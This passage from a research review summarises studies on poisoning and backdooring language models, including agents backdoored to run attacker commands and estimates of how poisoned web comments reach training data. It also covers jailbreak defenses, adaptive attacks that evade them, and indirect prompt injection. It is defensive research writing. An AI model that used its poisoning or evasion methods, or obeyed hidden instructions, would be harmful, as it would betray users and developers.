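The largest experiments on this question use language models. These are foundation models, which developers train on huge amounts of web text (pretraining) and then adapt to particular uses (post-training). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

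The larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, while 100 were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000.

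This is strong evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, at least for a simple behavior. It is weaker evidence that finished products are at risk, because making a model produce gibberish is of limited use to an attacker, and Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors from their pretraining experiments did not survive post-training.

Saha's poisoning attacks hardly feature in this part of the debate. Of his papers, Souly and colleagues cite only the one on litmus patterns, as an example of using a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. His attack on self-supervised models has had more influence on image research. The PatchSearch paper cites it throughout, and *DSBA* (2026), which presents a newer attack on such models, cites it along with CTRL.

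Several studies from 2026 test how far the result extends. *SilentCall* (2026) examines fine-tuning an agent, a model that can use software tools, to make a hidden tool call. In 161 training runs with different data mixtures, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, success was common, and the poisoned share of the data did not predict it. The number of poisoned examples again matters more than their share, but the number needed is several times higher than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

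A more ambitious backdoor seems to need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The attack was most successful with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger. In that case, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts.

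Hu and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates with a rare string of characters as the trigger. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% (about 500,000 documents) to 1.4% with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish. The size of the dataset was fixed, as in Saha's experiment on poisoning rates, so the results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data. There was also only one training run at each rate. Still, the results are a reason not to treat 250 documents as a general threshold.

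### When clean data helps the attacker

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data makes a poison stronger, whereas both sides of the debate assume that it either weakens the poison or makes no difference. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that they had marked with a white patch and labelled "7". When they put the patch on digits from classes they had not poisoned, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as sevens. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate was 60.5%.

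Their explanation is that the poisons alone are ambiguous. The label "7" could be due to the patch or to the digits under it. Clean images of the same digits with their proper labels rule out the digits, so the model attributes the label to the patch. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisons, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists change. If q is above zero, adding clean examples shrinks the last term and L rises towards 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which depends only on the number of poisons. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisons, q is zero and adding them has no effect.

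The formula matches the general shape of the results, including the need for a minimum number of poisons. With 100,000 clean examples, a language model needed about 500 poisons to learn a backdoor. But the formula leaves out an effect that Clarke and colleagues saw at very low poisoning rates. When each batch (the group of examples processed in one training step) contained less than one poison on average, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. They also point to earlier work in which the share of poisons mattered. In one study, poisons that made up less than about 5% of the human feedback used to train a chatbot failed to plant a backdoor that worked for any request.

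The poisoned share of the training data is also the natural measure when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general, because general damage has to compete with everything else the model learns. A backdoor faces less competition, since it only has to teach the model one rule about a signal that clean data rarely contain. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the loss of quality on clean text as a function of the poisoning rate, and finds that the relationship changes with model size and length of training.

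### Getting poisons into the data, and keeping their effect

If a few hundred documents can be enough, it matters how many of an attacker's documents reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for comments on public web pages, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Advertisements did not work because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

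Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favored one company over a competitor, without any trigger. Clean post-training removed more of this bias in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, which survived post-training better in larger models. The two studies differ in the behavior, the range of model sizes and the post-training, so it is unclear which trend would hold for the much larger models that companies deploy. A plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary post-training data give a model many chances to unlearn a general bias, but almost none to unlearn its response to a trigger that never appears in the data.

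## From 2023: defenses against jailbreaks of language models

In 2023, Saha began publishing on language models, and the attacks he studied changed from tampered training data to inputs given at test time. One such attack is a jailbreak, which gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse.

Saha had already studied test-time attacks through work on adversarial patches, which are small printed images that make a vision model give a wrong answer without any backdoor. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) improved a certified defense, meaning one that comes with a proof. The defense covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one mask hides any square patch covering up to 3% of the image. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair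 of masks, no single patch of that size can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defense. Training on the masked images with the highest loss raised the share of ImageNet test images with this guarantee from 58.1% to 62.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83.1% to 82.0%.

### A limit on computation

The main paper on jailbreaks, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), offers no such proof. It tests standard types of defense from image research on language models. Saha is the eighth of ten authors. The defenses were meant to stop an attack that other researchers had published in July 2023. The attack uses a computer search to find a string of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Adding the string to a harmful request makes the model less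 likely to refuse. The strings are usually gibberish, and some that work on open models also work on commercial ones such as ChatGPT.

Research on image attacks usually limits how much the attacker may change each pixel, so that the altered image looks normal to a person. Jain and colleagues argue that this limit makes little sense for chatbots, because nobody checks the prompts by eye and a prompt can be almost any length. They propose to limit the attacker's computation instead, measured by how many times the attacker can run a model. In their tests the limit was 513,000 runs spread over two models. Existing attacks on language models already take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image models, so a defense that increases the computation further can be useful even if an attacker with more computing power could break it.

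They also think defenders should focus first on the gray-box setting, where the attacker has neither the model's weights nor those of its input filter. Companies keep these weights secret for models like ChatGPT. With an open model, the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can fine-tune a copy until it no longer refuses anything.

The argument about open models holds for an attacker who wants forbidden information, but not for every attacker. Jain and colleagues themselves give the example of someone manipulating a customer service chatbot into paying a refund. If the chatbot runs on an open model, fine-tuning a private copy won't get the attacker the refund, but the attacker still knows the weights. White-box attacks are therefore a realistic threat to businesses that build on open models.

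### The perplexity filter

The first defense uses the fact that the attack strings are gibberish. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity measures how improbable the whole text is. A prompt of n tokens passes the filter if

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T

where xᵢ is the i-th token, p is its probability according to the model, and T is a threshold. The left side is the logarithm of the perplexity. A second version of the filter splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window exceeds the threshold, so a long, ordinary request cannot hide a short stretch of gibberish.

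Jain and colleagues set the threshold T at the highest value found in a standard collection of harmful requests without attack strings. Both versions of the filter then caught every attack on five open models from 2023, each with six or seven billion parameters, except that the basic version missed 1% of the attacks on one model. The filter detects signs of a machine-made attack, but at this threshold it lets through all the plainly worded harmful requests in the collection, so the model still has to refuse such requests.

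The filter also flagged many harmless prompts. On ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the basic version flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed version 8.9%. The windowed version's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model calculated the probabilities. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the windowed filter would produce about 90 false alarms for each attack it caught. Jain and colleagues call it "untenable" to reject one in ten harmless requests. They suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

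Jain and colleagues also tested the filter against an adaptive attacker. Nearly all of this attacker's prompts could pass the basic version, but the windowed version was harder to evade. Attacks that were harder to detect also tended to be weaker, and beyond a certain point they worked less well than asking the harmful question directly. In the most effective variant, 52% of the attacks succeeded without a filter and 32% passed the windowed filter. If succeeding and passing the filter were independent, about one attempt in six would do both. They were surprised by how well the filter worked, because attackers usually defeat such filters easily when the input is an image.

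### Paraphrasing and retokenization

The next two defenses alter every prompt before it reaches the model. In the paraphrasing defense, ChatGPT rewords the prompt. The new version should keep the meaning of a normal request but lose the exact sequence of tokens that makes an attack string work.

Retokenization keeps the text but splits it into smaller tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". Jain and colleagues did this by randomly skipping some of the steps that join characters into longer tokens. Skipping 40% of these steps worked best.

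| Model (2023) | Attack, no defense | Attack, paraphrased | Attack, retokenized | Harmful request without attack or defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 52% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | – | 95% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | – | 78% | 78% |

The figures are success rates for the attacker. Judged against the last column, paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped only slightly on Alpaca, which answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, so removing the attack string could not make it safe. The small improvement came from ChatGPT, which sometimes recognized a harmful request and refused to paraphrase it.

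Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues measured quality by how often another language model preferred the answers to those of an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT occasionally answered a request instead of rewriting it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing also requires a call to a second model for every prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend paraphrasing only prompts that a detector flags, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer rather than a refusal.

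Saha and his coauthors showed in one white-box demonstration that an attacker can get a chosen string through a paraphrasing model unchanged. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who does not know the model or its instructions, but left that for future work. So although they argue for gray-box security, most of their evidence on adaptive attackers comes from white-box tests.

Retokenization was the milder option, but it was less effective. More than half of the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still succeeded, and the quality score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Retokenizing harmful requests that had no attack string also raised the share Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in their normal tokenization, and they seem to refuse less reliably when the tokens are unfamiliar. Jain and colleagues suggested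 including retokenized text in fine-tuning to correct this, but did not try it.

### Training the model to refuse

In image research, the standard defense is adversarial training, where the developer creates new attacks at each training step and teaches the model to handle them. This was impractical for language models because finding a single attack string could take hours on several graphics processors. Jain and colleagues instead took harmful prompts that people had written for earlier safety tests and mixed them into ordinary training data at a rate of 20%, with a refusal as the correct answer.

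Training on harmful prompts barely reduced the attack's success against Alpaca. The attack succeeded 96% of the time with normal training, 96% when harmful prompts were mixed in from the start, and 95% when they were added in a further round of training. The further round did reduce the success of harmful requests without an attack string from 95% to 89%, but it lowered answer quality by about one point. Another version, which was also trained away from harmful answers, repeated the same word over and over in response to almost any prompt.

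None of the training examples contained a machine-made attack string. In the experiment, learning to refuse human-written requests gave almost no protection against these strings, but the results don't show how well real adversarial training would work.

### How to read the success rates

All these success rates depend on a crude measure. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of about thirty phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so an answer that avoids these phrases but is useless to the attacker counts as a success. The choice of measure can make a large difference. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, but only 2.7% when a language model judged the responses by stricter rules.

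The error is probably smaller in the 2023 experiments, which used English requests. Jain and colleagues also looked through the retokenized responses to confirm they were coherent. The comparisons between defenses are more trustworthy than the individual rates because the measure was the same throughout.

A defense that limits attacks to a 5% success rate per attempt may offer little protection if attackers can keep trying. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, every request succeeded at least once by keyword matching, and half did under the stricter judge.

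### Later tests with stronger attackers

Jain and colleagues could not tell whether filters are a better defense for text than for images, or whether the 2023 methods of searching for attacks were just poor. The search is slow because words cannot be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can. The researchers wrote that better search methods might put language models in the same position as image models, for which attackers have broken nearly every defense of this kind.

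Attackers soon adapted to the filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto requirement for new attacks, many of which now aim for natural-looking text. Its threat model limits both perplexity and the attacker's total computation, and so adopts the budget idea from 2023.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a more direct answer in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defenses, including perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and a form of adversarial training, against attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a product review. Each defense failed more than half the time against attacks designed for it. One of the two agents had followed the hidden instructions in only 9% of cases when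 it had no defense and the attacker made no special effort. The perplexity filter, with a threshold set similarly to Jain and colleagues', flagged 1% of the adaptive attacks.

This suggests that the filter's good results in 2023 were due more to weak search methods than to any lasting advantage of text. However, Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense, and both agents ran on small open models. Their results do not show how well a filter works when its details are secret, which is the case Jain and colleagues cared about most.

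*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. It criticizes researchers for testing most new defenses only on fixed sets of known attacks, which it calls worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier. By that standard the 2023 paper was fairly careful, since it tested the filter and both ways of altering prompts against adaptive attacks.

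Adversarial training has become more practical. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an automated method that produces many thousands of varied attacks, which Google DeepMind included in the training data for Gemini 2.5. Jain and colleagues had ruled this out two years earlier because it required too much computation. The Gemini work concerns hidden instructions rather than jailbreaks, but adversarial training against either faced the same obstacle.

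Some attackers need no search. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 13.3% with no defense and 16.0% with a defense that rewrites each prompt in seven ways and takes a majority vote over the results.

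Like Saha's work on patches, two of the other defenses in the test come with proofs. The proofs assume that the attack is confined to a limited stretch of text at the end of the prompt. In this test, the harmful intent ran through the whole prompt, so the proofs did not apply.

Pratap and colleagues also write that defenses sometimes make models less safe, because the success rate of attacks rose in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense. But the success rate against one model fell from 24% to 11% with a perplexity filter that had flagged nothing, so differences of this size may be chance. The choice of model clearly mattered more, since four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense. The test does not contradict the 2023 results, but it shows that they covered only a small part of the problem, since they concerned only machine-made strings.

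### What deployed classifiers cost

Companies have since turned to classifiers that judge what a text is about. *Exstill* (2026) collects the published figures, including those for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. One classifier screens the user's input and another screens the model's output. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In the company's tests on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

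The extra computation and the rate of refusing harmless queries then fell sharply. In 2026 Anthropic put the extra computation at about 1%, based on traffic to Claude Opus 4. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system refused one in 2,000 harmless queries. The windowed perplexity filter of 2023 flagged one in eleven harmless benchmark instructions. The comparison is rough because benchmark instructions differ from real traffic, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The filter's advantage is that it needs hardly any extra computation, since the model processes the prompt anyway.

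The average rate of wrongly flagged requests across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. A chemist using the early system for advanced work could have been wrongly flagged more often than an ordinary user of the perplexity filter.

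OpenAI saves computation by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that its slower Safety Reasoner examines, as *Exstill* also describes. Jain and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, in which a filter that needs little computation sends suspicious prompts on to other defenses. However, OpenAI reports that monitoring its Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools takes significant computation.

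### Saha's other language model papers

Saha co-authored several other papers on language models with Goldstein's group. Two are about detecting machine-written text, which matters for safety because it can help expose fraud and disinformation. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) examines whether a hidden statistical signal in generated text survives rewriting, and Jain and colleagues took their paraphrasing procedure from it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) presents a detector that needs no watermark and no training on examples of machine-written text. *Bring Your Own Data!* (2023) covers testing language models without labelled data. It bears on safety less directly, though its finding that LLaMA copes well with broken-up tokens was part of the case for retokenization. *NEFTune* (2024) adds random noise during fine-tuning to improve a model's answers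 and is not a safety paper. In the newest paper, from 2025, Li and colleagues use language models to generate memorable passphrases, a contribution to computer security in general. The bibliography *Aniruddha Saha* on csauthors.net, which runs to 2025, lists no later work.
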